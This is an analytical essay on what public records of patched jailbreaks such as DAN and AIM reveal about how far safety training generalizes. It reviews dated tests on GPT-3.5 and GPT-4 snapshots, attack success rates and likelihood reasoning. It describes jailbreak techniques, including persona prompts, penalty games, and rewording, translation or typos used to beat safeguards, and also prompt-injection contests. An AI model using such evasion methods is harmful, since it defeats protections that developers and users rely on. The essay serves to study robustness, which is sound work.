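# What public records of patched jailbreaks can and cannot show about how far safety training generalizes

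## What is a jailbreak patch history, and what is it taken to show?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The standard example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a family of prompts that ChatGPT users began writing and sharing in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. DAN is a persona jailbreak, which tells the model to play a character that doesn't follow the model's usual rules. There are other persona jailbreaks, such as AIM, but none has a longer public record.

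The first DAN prompt appeared on Reddit in mid-December 2022. Within days, some users found that it no longer worked, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Others changed the wording until it did, and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, which added a game with penalties for dropping the character, came out on 4 February 2023. Three days later, users posted DAN 6.0 and a shortened version called SAM, for "Simple DAN", and Vice reported that OpenAI seemed by then to have put in extra filters. A table in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the series had reached DAN 9.0 by 6 March. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which traced 1,405 jailbreaks across Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, reports that the original prompt and its close copies stopped spreading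 after October 2023.

A patch history is a public, dated record of jailbreaks that worked, stopped working and gave way to variants. A variant is a reworded or adapted version of a known jailbreak. A patch is any change the developer makes to the model or the system around it that is meant to stop a known jailbreak. Most of the record consists of forum posts, but some of it is more organized. For example, Jailbreak Chat, a website that Fortune described in April 2023, let visitors vote prompts up or down by how well they worked.

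Sources disagree about the history of DAN. The press and Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an online guide to internet culture, credit different users with the first prompt. Liu and colleagues date DAN 5.0 to 25 February, three weeks later than the press does. The version numbers also don't count patches, because users revised the prompt for reasons that required no change by OpenAI. DAN 2.0 came out one day after the first guide because of "some problems with the original", and further versions followed when users noticed that certain words in their own prompts made ChatGPT break character.

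Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge scores as obtaining the forbidden answer. The rate depends a good deal on the judge's criteria. Shen and colleagues counted a success only if the reply answered the question, whereas Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, counted any reply that stayed on the topic of the forbidden request, whatever its quality, and labeled unclear cases separately. The rate also needs a baseline, since a model may answer some "forbidden" questions without any jailbreak. Every attempt succeeded in two of the eight categories that Liu and colleagues tested, but they drew no conclusions from those two because OpenAI did not seem to restrict the topics.

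Anyone reporting a jailbreak test also has to say which version of the model they tested. For the OpenAI models in their main tests, Shen and colleagues used snapshots (fixed, dated versions of a model) from March 2023 so that others could repeat the work. They also ran jailbreaks on later versions. Wei and colleagues collected their data on each model within six days to limit the effect of incremental updates. The Reddit users, by contrast, typed into "ChatGPT", an alias, which is a stable name that can point to different snapshots over time. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told The Washington Post in December 2022 that the company was updating the model every week.

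### Where a patch can go

A message to a deployed chatbot can pass through five layers, though not every service has all of them. First, account controls determine who may use the service and let the developer warn, limit or suspend a user. An input classifier, a separate model, screens the user's message and can block it. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, goes before the user's message. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then determine the reply. Finally, an output classifier screens the reply and can withhold it.

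Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests, without changing the other four layers. A developer who wants to stop DAN can retrain the model, teach a classifier to spot the prompt, or add a line to the system prompt. All three fixes may look much the same to the user, who gets a refusal today for a request that went through last week.

### Two inferences from the same posts

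The common argument from a patch history runs like this:

1. The old persona prompt used to obtain forbidden answers, and then it stopped working.
2. A reworded prompt soon obtained the same kind of answer.
3. Therefore training taught the model to refuse that wording and not the harmful request.

The conclusion is that the fix was a narrow patch, one that stops the published prompt and close copies but little else. Reddit users had a simple version of this idea by 6 February 2023, when, according to Know Your Meme, they began to wonder whether OpenAI was training ChatGPT to stop responding to the name DAN, and whether a different name would get round it.

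The argument is backed by a respectable theory, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. A model's first round of training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so the model can follow a request in a form that nobody trained it to refuse. In their clearest example, GPT-4 in 2023 could read a text encoding but did not treat it with the same caution as plain English. If rewording a persona prompt also takes it outside the safety data, the narrow reading follows.

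Wei and colleagues instead attributed DAN's success to competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and DAN includes so many instructions about the character that the training to follow them outweighs the training to refuse. Under this explanation, a variant can succeed even against a model that has learned something quite general about harmful requests. It only has to push the model to follow instructions more strongly than the last variant did, and DAN 5.0, with its penalties, looks designed to do that.

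Some early reports also fit poorly with the conclusion people usually draw from DAN, that training taught the model to refuse the prompt's wording. The Washington Post reported that when the first DAN began to fail, ChatGPT would refuse certain questions, including some about covid-19, "even in its DAN persona". Vice got a similar result in February, when the chatbot agreed to play DAN and then, in character, turned down two requests. If the model had learned to refuse the wording, one would expect it to refuse to play the character. These reports cover only a handful of conversations, and nobody recorded how the model had responded to the same requests a month before.

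Persona jailbreaks matter especially in this debate for two reasons. First, they dominate the early record. Of the 78 jailbreaks that Liu and colleagues gathered up to April 2023, 97% relied on some form of pretence. Second, refusal may belong to a character the model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, refusing harmful requests would be something the Assistant does, and a model playing another character might not refuse.

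Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character inside three open models, two from 2024 and one from 2025. They had each model answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles and recorded its average internal activity in each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the activity of the default assistant. This gave them a direction, the assistant axis, that measures how assistant-like the model is at a given moment. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on other identities completely, and movement along the axis changed how often persona jailbreaks worked. The researchers concluded that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character.

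A second experiment supports the account only in part. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a "compliant persona" direction to the internal activity of two small models from 2024. On 313 harmful requests, refusals by the Llama model fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and those by the Qwen model from 69.0% to 31.9%. Removing the direction at a late layer restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. The effect is large and the control is good, but 56% of the Llama replies under the compliant persona were degenerate, leaving 42% that really got past the refusal. The compliant direction was also nearly at right angles to the assistant axis, so making a model more compliant is not the same as making it less like the Assistant, and the account needs evidence about the latter.

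Results for actual persona prompts are also mixed. *Persistent Personas* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona at first followed harmful requests more often than models without one, but also refused more harmless requests. As the conversation went on, the extra compliance faded and refusals of harmless requests increased.

If the account is nevertheless right, a persona prompt leaves the harmful request unchanged and changes only who is supposed to be answering. A model that refuses DAN but complies with the next persona would seem to have learned to recognise DAN, so a persona variant looks like cleaner evidence of a narrow patch than, say, a request in another language. But the account also allows a milder reading, in which the patch may have made the model somewhat harder to draw out of its usual character, enough to resist the old prompt but not a stronger one. Developers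 also have a reason to limit persona patches. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks are close in meaning to ordinary requests for games and role play, so a patch broad enough to stop every persona might also block harmless fiction.

The same posts can also lead to the opposite inference, that the model is gaining general robustness, meaning resistance that extends to jailbreaks the developer has not seen. One DAN prompt after another has stopped working, and the replacements keep getting longer, a trend that Shen and colleagues measured month by month through 2023. Developers made similar claims about robustness at the time. Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less than GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's description of its model Claude v1.3 as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". Liu and colleagues found some independent support.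 In the six categories that OpenAI restricted, their 78 jailbreaks succeeded in about 83% of attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% on GPT-4.

Those figures are out of date and compare two different models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of any patch. A more serious problem with inferring general improvement from patched jailbreaks is that ten narrow patches would stop ten jailbreaks just as surely as one general improvement would. The pessimistic argument has the opposite problem, because one variant can still work even if the model has become much better at resisting everything else that users tried that month and gave up on.

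### Three questions that the records merge

Either reading of a patch history depends on whether the developer changed anything on purpose, where it made the change, and how far the change reaches. People who post about patches tend to answer all three questions at once with a phrase like "they patched it".

There is little evidence that OpenAI patched DAN on purpose. The company declined to comment on it to The Washington Post and to Vice. Users suspected that OpenAI was closing their loopholes but had no confirmation. Shen and colleagues wrote only that the original DAN family stopped spreading "potentially" because of patching. Rumman Chowdhury, who was helping to organise a mass public test of chatbots, told Fortune (2023) in May that the whole process was "scattershot". She said that people find something, it goes viral, and it may or may not get fixed, depending on how egregious it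 is or how influential the person who found it is. When a model changes weekly, a jailbreak can also stop working without anyone at the company having heard of it.

Contemporary accounts of the same few months differed on where OpenAI had made the patches. Vice wrote of additional filters, while the Reddit users talked about training. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, wrote that OpenAI would "adjust or add guidelines", an outside expert she interviewed spoke of holes in its filters, and Liu and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had "started to ban" the older patterns. Taken literally, these phrases place the patch in a classifier, in the weights, perhaps in the system prompt, or nowhere in particular. None of these people could see inside the system. The narrow reading depends on the patch's location because its conclusion is about training. If OpenAI stopped DAN with an input classifier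 that recognised the text, the patch didn't change the underlying model, and the next variant's success is evidence about the classifier, not about how refusal training generalizes.

Patches vary in reach. One might cover every prompt that uses the name DAN but no other persona, while another might cover every persona but no other type of jailbreak. A variant that works shows only that the patch doesn't cover it, and how much that tells us depends on how much the variant differs from the original. Renaming the character is a small change, while adding a game with penalties is a bigger one and arguably makes it a different attack. When Shen and colleagues grouped their jailbreaks by how closely the texts matched, "dan" was the top keyword in four of the eleven largest groups. So a user who reports that DAN is working again may be using a text that has little in common with the one that stopped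 working.

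## Why does the same record fit several explanations?

At least four explanations fit the simplest patch history, in which users post that an old persona prompt has stopped working and somebody posts a working variant a few days later.

The developer may have trained the model or an input classifier to recognise the jailbreak's wording, which is the narrow patch described in the usual argument. A persona fix is broader because it stops all characters of one style, such as those that claim to have no rules, whatever their names. It does not stop other styles of character or other types of jailbreak.

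Another possibility is that general robustness improved and people still found a variant because they searched harder. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. The institute's experts broke both with universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. They broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later one. A patch history would list both as broken. The institute credits extra monitoring as well as safety training for the improvement, so the later system was more robust, but its model's weights were not necessarily so.

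Finally, the prompt may have stopped working without any fix aimed at it. An update made for another purpose can change what a model refuses, and so can a new system prompt. Anthropic found in 2026 that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. A prompt can also fail by chance, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran attacks that had succeeded and found that many did not work reliably even against the same model. Those attacks were indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, but the same randomness affects jailbreaks.

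The explanations predict different results for five kinds of prompt. One is a benign probe, which puts a harmless question inside the old jailbreak to test whether the wording alone triggers refusal.

| Explanation | Exact old prompt | Paraphrase | New persona | Unrelated jailbreak | Benign probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording fix | Fails | Works, unless very close to the original | Works | Works as before | Model refuses |
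| Persona fix | Fails | Fails | Fails if the style is similar | Works as before | Model refuses or drops the character |
| General gain | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Model answers |
| No aimed fix | Fails by chance or after an unrelated change | Much like the exact prompt | Could go either way | Could go either way | Model usually answers |

A typical forum thread reports what happened with the exact prompt and one success with a paraphrase or a new persona. Every row is consistent with such a thread, since "mostly fails" allows an occasional success and a persona fix allows a new style to work. The unrelated jailbreak and the benign probe would separate the explanations much better, but someone who wants a forbidden answer has no reason to put a harmless question inside a jailbreak that no longer works. Vice's conversation with a ChatGPT that agreed to play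 DAN but still refused comes closest to a benign probe. More than one explanation can also be true at once, as when a developer adds a filter for one prompt in the same week that it releases a better model.

### How far a variant should change a reader's mind

Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first than under the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls this the General Law of Likelihood, and measures the strength of the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second. A reader who starts with even odds between two explanations and sees evidence with a ratio of 9 should end at odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the evidence looks.

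Every fix in the table predicts that the old prompt will fail, so its failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any two of them. If the history favours a narrow patch over a general one, that evidence must come from the variant's result.

Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) notes that users of the law generally restrict it to simple statistical hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each outcome. The claim that safety training fixes only the cases it has seen doesn't assign these probabilities. Until someone specifies how often a new attempt would succeed and how many attempts people made, the likelihood ratio can't be calculated, and supporters can adjust the claim afterwards to fit whatever people post.

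### The calculation

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, because all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack has not become more effective.

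Suppose p is 0.20 after a narrow patch and 0.01 after a general one. These values are made up for illustration.

| New attempts (N) | Chance of a variant after a narrow patch | Chance after a general patch | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | about 9 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.63 | about 1.6 |
| 1,000 | practically 1 | practically 1 | practically 1 |

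A variant that appears after ten people each try once is fairly good evidence for the narrow patch. If those ten people made 1,000 attempts in total, a variant would be almost no evidence of which patch was used, even though each attempt is twenty times less likely to succeed against the general patch.

A record that a model was broken doesn't show how hard it was to break. Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, an average of roughly a thousand a day per model. Every model was broken at least once, but the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 600 for a 95% chance of breaking Opus and about 34 for Gemini. Both models faced many thousands of attempts, so a list of broken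 models would have hidden the seventeenfold difference in attack success rates.

A more detailed list would have preserved some of the difference between models. Each of the 37 scored scenarios had at least one successful attack against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 13 had one against Opus 4.5. Even that difference can disappear with more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and eventually elicited every target behaviour from every model.

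Researchers have made the same mistake with much better data than a forum's. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined an older comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. The reported success rates, 89% and 31%, measured different things. The first took the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second took a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.

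Readers of patch histories end up making a similarly mismatched comparison, between a handful of attempts at the old prompt and the best of an unknown number of new ones. A few users paste in the old prompt, get a refusal and report that it no longer works, and then a crowd tries new wordings until one does. Chouldechova and colleagues accept attacks as an "existence proof" that a system can misbehave, and a working variant is good evidence of that. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system misbehaves, or whether it misbehaves less than it used to.

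### If the attempts are not independent

People copy each other, so real attempts aren't independent. If 500 users paste the same text, they have tested one idea 500 times. There may be few enough separate ideas that a variant is still informative. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the most widely successful template was used in 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all by one person.

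But people also learn from each other, which raises p as the search goes on. Participants in that competition began to break several models faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because they had found a strategy that worked and were reusing it. With this learning, finding a variant becomes nearly certain and the likelihood ratio reaches 1 sooner than the formula predicts.

Targets also differ in difficulty, which can make the formula badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in results Anthropic published, strong prompt injections against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts with the same p would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. The shortfall is smaller for Claude Opus 5, a later model. Schneier (2026), in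 *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, where independence would give about 3%.

Differences in difficulty between targets would explain the shortfall. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success against half the targets and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is then 5% with one attempt, 33% with ten and 50% with a hundred, and further attempts add almost nothing. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyzes the general case. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added, but the average over problems of very unequal difficulty can improve much more slowly.

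Forum users can try several harmful requests and post whichever one the chatbot answers, so one weak request is enough to put a variant on the record. The variant would be stronger evidence of a narrow patch if users chose requests at random. Suppose a general patch made the chatbot refuse 60% of harmful requests no matter how often users tried. Even unlimited attempts at a randomly chosen request would then succeed only 40% of the time, and a success would favour the narrow patch by 2.5 to 1.

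### What the failed attempts would add

Suppose the reader knows how many attempts failed before the first success. After a narrow patch with p = 0.20, the chance that the first success comes on exactly the 30th attempt is 0.8^29 × 0.20, or about 0.0003. After a general patch with p = 0.01, it is 0.99^29 × 0.01, or about 0.0075. The variant that users would post as proof of a narrow patch therefore favours the general one by 24 to 1. With these values, a first success favours the general patch only if it comes after the 15th attempt.

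Failed attempts therefore provide information that a list of successes lacks. People who post jailbreaks have little reason to count their failures, but organised tests do count them. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from a contest in attacking an email assistant, records how many submissions each successful team made before its first success. The average was 89 against text classifiers and 506 against a language model used as a judge. Teams got past both defences, but the judge took nearly six times as many submissions. The spread around each average was larger than the average, so a single team's count would have been a poor guide, and the figures exclude teams that never succeeded.

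The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. Attempts by Shade, an automated attacker, rarely succeeded against the Beam model in areas such as cyber and influence operations, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios. A patch history contains something like the per-scenario measure but usually lacks the per-attempt success rate.

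The cost of finding a jailbreak can stand in for a count of attempts. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) ran the same automated attacks on four current models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across all the fields tested. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. These figures apply to FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker might do better. Even so, if a variant for each model appeared on a forum, the posts would look alike despite the difference in cost.

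Elapsed time is a rougher substitute, because readers can't estimate effort from it without knowing how many people were trying. One hobbyist working evenings for three weeks may make fewer attempts than a popular forum makes in an afternoon.

A long run of failed attacks is also limited evidence. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed. If those attempts were independent, they would make a success rate above about 0.05% unlikely. Willison still advised against relying on the result where an attack could do irreversible damage. That caution is justified because the estimate applies only to attackers who resemble the ones who took part.

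### Fast variants and near copies

Supporters of the narrow reading can point to variants that appeared within hours or changed only a few words. A variant's speed is strong evidence for their reading only if few attempts came before it. In the example above, a variant that works on the first try has a likelihood ratio of 20. But when thousands of people use the same chatbot, they can make many attempts within hours. At the competition's pace of about a thousand attempts a day per model, the ratio would drop to about 1.6 in under three hours.

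Near copies provide better evidence. There are only so many ways to change a few words, which limits the search, and a general gain in robustness should stop a close copy about as often as the original. But the original might also have worked if sent again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, with no jailbreak. On a single attempt, none succeeded, according to an automated judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, the judge found at least one success for half of them, and an informal check by hand put the figure at 42%. So when a user swaps two words, tries again and gets an answer, the retry may be the reason rather than the new words.

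A near copy is strong evidence when someone has run it and the old prompt repeatedly, with the same request and on the same model snapshot. Suppose the old prompt failed all 20 times and the near copy worked 12 times out of 20. If the wording made no difference, all 12 successes would come from the near copy only about once in 44,000 such tests. That result would count heavily against a persona fix or a general gain as the reason the old prompt failed. An ordinary update could still explain it if the model is sensitive to small changes of wording, so the tester would also need to try the same kind of rewording on a jailbreak the developer had never seen.

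## What happened when the same jailbreaks were run on dated versions of a model?

Several researchers have run the same jailbreaks and questions on different versions of a model, which forum users rarely do. The tests with the most useful controls used OpenAI models from 2023 and early 2024. Because those models are old, the results are a poor guide to how easily current chatbots can be jailbroken, but they come closer to direct observation of a patch than any forum thread does.

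### When the jailbreaks stopped working

Shen and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They chose 55 prompts, five from each of the eleven largest groups in their collection. With each prompt, they asked GPT-3.5 the same 390 forbidden questions five times, which comes to 107,250 attempts. They compared snapshots dated 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. They also tried 129 less common jailbreaks, and asked the questions with no jailbreak at all. They used ChatGLM, a small open model, to label whether each reply answered the question, and its labels matched their own on 90% of a sample of 400.

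| Attack success rate on GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 prompts, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Best of the 55 prompts | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| 129 less common prompts, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| No jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |

The jailbreaks' average success rate barely changed between the March and June versions. By November it had fallen by 57 percentage points, and 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time. Three of the less common prompts still worked more than 80% of the time.

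In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found little change in GPT-3.5 between March and June. They tested AIM, the prompt with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat, on 100 sensitive questions and labeled the replies by hand. AIM got direct answers to all 100 from the March snapshot and to 96 from the June one. Anyone who had followed DAN on Reddit would have expected a steadier decline, with one prompt after another failing through the spring.

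One possible reason for the mismatch is that researchers tested the snapshots through OpenAI's API, while most forum users used the ChatGPT website. If OpenAI patched jailbreaks that spring, it may have changed the website's filters or system prompt, or a version of the model it never offered as a snapshot. Some reported patches may also never have happened.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, recorded a drop in jailbreak success as it happened. Every two weeks they ran a range of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 160 forbidden questions and having GPT-4 judge a single reply to each. They accessed both models by alias rather than by dated snapshot. On 16 February 2024, success on GPT-3.5 began to fall for every attack except one, just after the alias had moved from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. The GPT-4 alias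 pointed to a June 2023 snapshot throughout, and only two attacks on it weakened, both slightly.

The GPT-3.5 alias never pointed to the November snapshot. Someone using it would have kept the June model until mid-February, then lost a set of jailbreaks at once, and could reasonably have posted that OpenAI had just patched them. But Shen and colleagues' results show that by early November OpenAI already had a version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most such prompts. A patch history records when users received a changed model, which can be months after the developer changed it.

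These results make chance an unlikely explanation for the big drops. They also don't fit the idea that OpenAI was closing loopholes one at a time, at least in the models it offered to programmers, because most of the drop in attack success came when one snapshot replaced another. But a new snapshot can differ from the old one in many ways, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether OpenAI was targeting jailbreaks. GPT-4's steady results are evidence against OpenAI having put a single new filter in front of both models in February, because that should have weakened the same attacks on both.

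Chu and colleagues also saw small fluctuations after the switch, when the snapshot's name no longer changed, and suspected further updates. Some of the fluctuations could have been due to chance. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that when a model answered the same prompt ten times, judges' scores did not vary for most prompts. For nearly one in five prompts, however, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

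### Why one test found 10% and another found 51%

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested hand-written jailbreaks on the same three snapshots of GPT-3.5, with the same 390 questions. Their success rate was 77.2% on the March snapshot, 66.1% on the June one and 51.3% on the November one. This looks like a gradual decline, whereas Shen and colleagues found no decline at first and then a sharp drop to 10.3%.

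Most of the difference in November probably comes from how the two tests counted successes. Shen and colleagues averaged over all attempts, while Takemoto tried 24 prompts on each question and counted the question as a success if any worked. If each prompt independently had a 10.3% chance of working on each question, at least one of the 24 would work 93% of the time. The counting rule could therefore more than account for the gap, though it doesn't explain why Takemoto's figure was below 93%.

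One reason is that the successes were concentrated in a few topics. In November, at least one prompt worked on every question about legal opinions and political lobbying, and on at least 83% of those about financial advice, health and pornography. These five of the thirteen categories accounted for about 71% of all successes, and GPT-3.5 answered many of their questions without a jailbreak. The rate was 10% for illegal activity and physical harm and 6.7% for fraud, and extra attempts help little on questions the model will almost never answer.

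Takemoto's judge also seems to have been stricter. He asked each question 25 times without a jailbreak, counted it as a success if any reply answered it, and got 34.4% for November. Shen and colleagues averaged single replies to the same questions from the same snapshot and got 41.6%. Counting the best of 25 replies can't give a lower rate than averaging them, so the difference must come from the judging, unless the model behind the snapshot's name had changed. Takemoto used GPT-3.5 as his judge instead of ChatGLM. A stricter judge would also help to explain why his March result was only 77.2%, when Shen and colleagues' best single prompt got 99.8%.

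The two papers also used different prompts. Takemoto took 24 from eight groups, apparently in an earlier version of Shen and colleagues' collection, while Shen and colleagues took theirs from eleven. Neither paper reports results that isolate the effect of this difference.

The choice of questions can matter even more. When Takemoto tried hand-written jailbreaks on a different set of 50 harmful requests, with a judge that graded each reply on a scale, the success rate on the November snapshot was 8%. Results also vary between studies that use the same jailbreak. With AIM, Chen and colleagues got direct answers to 31% of their questions from GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, while Chu and colleagues got 62% on what seems to be the same snapshot. Chu and colleagues' questions were much easier to get answered, since GPT-4 answered 38% of them without a jailbreak, compared with 5% of Chen and colleagues'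 questions.

Both November results can therefore be right. By then, the average jailbreak worked less often than asking plainly, getting GPT-3.5 to answer 10.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the same questions asked plainly. But trying 24 jailbreaks still succeeded more often than asking plainly 25 times, by 51.3% to 34.4%. Takemoto's measure better reflects the situation of forum users, who need only one working prompt. Shen and colleagues' average is better evidence about what happened to the jailbreaks already in circulation.

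Even the direction of a trend can depend on such choices. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compares successive models on a different problem, the gap between writing code that works and code that is also secure. Google's models narrowed that gap significantly only when the researchers allowed 50 attempts per task. For three other developers, comparing only the oldest and newest versions would have hidden a period in which the gap widened. Chen and colleagues had only two versions of each OpenAI model to compare, so they couldn't have seen such a reversal.

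### Whether GPT-3.5 refused the wording or the request

Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, inside the jailbreaks that had stopped working, and the November snapshot refused to answer. They give no count of these refusals, but the result is hard to explain if the model had only become better at recognising harmful requests. They inferred that OpenAI might have added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks.

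The main results support the same conclusion on a much larger scale. GPT-3.5 would answer many of the 390 questions without a jailbreak, so they served as rough benign probes. Between March and November, the success rate without a jailbreak barely changed, while the rate with one fell from well above that level to well below it. In November, at least three in ten attempts with a jailbreak failed where the plain question would have been answered.

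A jailbreak can do worse than a plain question even when nobody has patched it. In Takemoto's tests, hand-written jailbreaks did about 10 points worse than plain questions on both GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro, which he attributed to the prompts having been written for GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues describe a prompt with a sexual theme that made GPT-3.5 decline, in character, to write campaign emails. But a poor match between prompt and question can't explain the November result. The same combinations had worked well on the same family of models in June, so something about the model or the system around it had changed.

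Shen and colleagues altered the prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, having a model paraphrase them, or adding random typos. The average success rate against this safeguard rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method. The smallest increase came from typos in 1% of the words, which didn't change the meaning. These figures are the usual evidence that the safeguard was narrow.

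The figures for reworded jailbreaks are not directly comparable with the 10.3%, which is for one fixed text per jailbreak. The researchers report that it took between 7.1 and 9.6 rewordings on average to beat the original's score. Anyone who keeps rewording until the score improves will report an improvement, and the researchers ran no control in which they kept resending the unchanged prompt. Luck could have contributed a good deal to the rise if they scored each rewording on only a few questions, but it could hardly have produced a rise this large if they used all 390.

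The safeguard was probably doing more than matching exact text, because a typical rewording did no better than the prompt it came from. Even the successful rewordings left the average below the 41.6% that users could get by asking plainly. With between one and four rewordings on average, the best result rose from 47.7% to between 51.7% and 85.7%, still below June's 99.7%.

The dates of the prompts are another hint that the safeguard worked on more than exact copies. Shen and colleagues say they tested the latest prompt in each group, and five of the eleven groups contain prompts posted after 6 November 2023. If they always did so, about five of the 55 prompts are newer than the snapshot's date. None of the 55 averaged above 47.7%, so the newer prompts must have done fairly badly too. But each belonged to a group of similar texts, most of them older, so these were hardly new kinds of jailbreak.

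These results weaken two explanations for the change, a general gain in robustness and an unrelated update. A general gain should have left the model willing to add 1 and 1, and an unrelated update usually should have too. The remaining explanation is that the safeguard recognized the wording or style of known jailbreaks. "Narrow patch" is only partly accurate, because the safeguard stopped most of 184 published prompts and most first attempts at rewording them. The test can't show how it would have treated a jailbreak unlike any on the internet.

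It also can't show whether the safeguard was in the model's weights, where the usual argument from patch histories requires it to be. An input classifier that recognised old jailbreaks would block a sum inside one of them, and a model trained to refuse many old jailbreaks might refuse the sum too, because it had learned to refuse anything that looked like one.

Chu and colleagues' results also fit the idea that the new snapshot recognised familiar wording, though less decisively. After the alias moved in February 2024, success rates fell sharply for AIM and two other popular hand-written prompts, and for most attacks that disguise the question. Three automated attacks, which write or alter prompts for each question, remained fairly effective. But the automated attacks could revise a prompt up to 50 times, while the hand-written prompts were used unchanged, so the automated attacks would also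 have done better if the new snapshot had simply become more robust in general.

### A different pattern in GPT-4

Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-4 look quite different from the GPT-3.5 collapse. With the AIM jailbreak, GPT-4 directly answered 78% of their questions in March 2023 and 31% in June. But the share of the same questions it answered without a jailbreak also fell, from 21% to 5%.

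The test gives no clear sign that OpenAI aimed a fix at AIM. Such a fix should have reduced the success rate with AIM by more than the rate without it. The rate with AIM fell by about 60%, and the rate for plain questions by about 76%. The odds of success, which make high and low rates easier to compare, fell roughly eightfold with AIM and fivefold without it, but 100 questions are too few to tell whether that difference is real. A filter that recognised the text of AIM should also have blocked it whatever the question, yet AIM still worked on 31 of the 100 questions.

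These figures are consistent with a general improvement in safety, but also with a change that had little to do with safety. According to Wei and colleagues' theory of competing objectives, persona prompts such as AIM exploit a model's training to follow instructions. A model that became worse at following instructions might therefore resist AIM even if its safety training had not improved.

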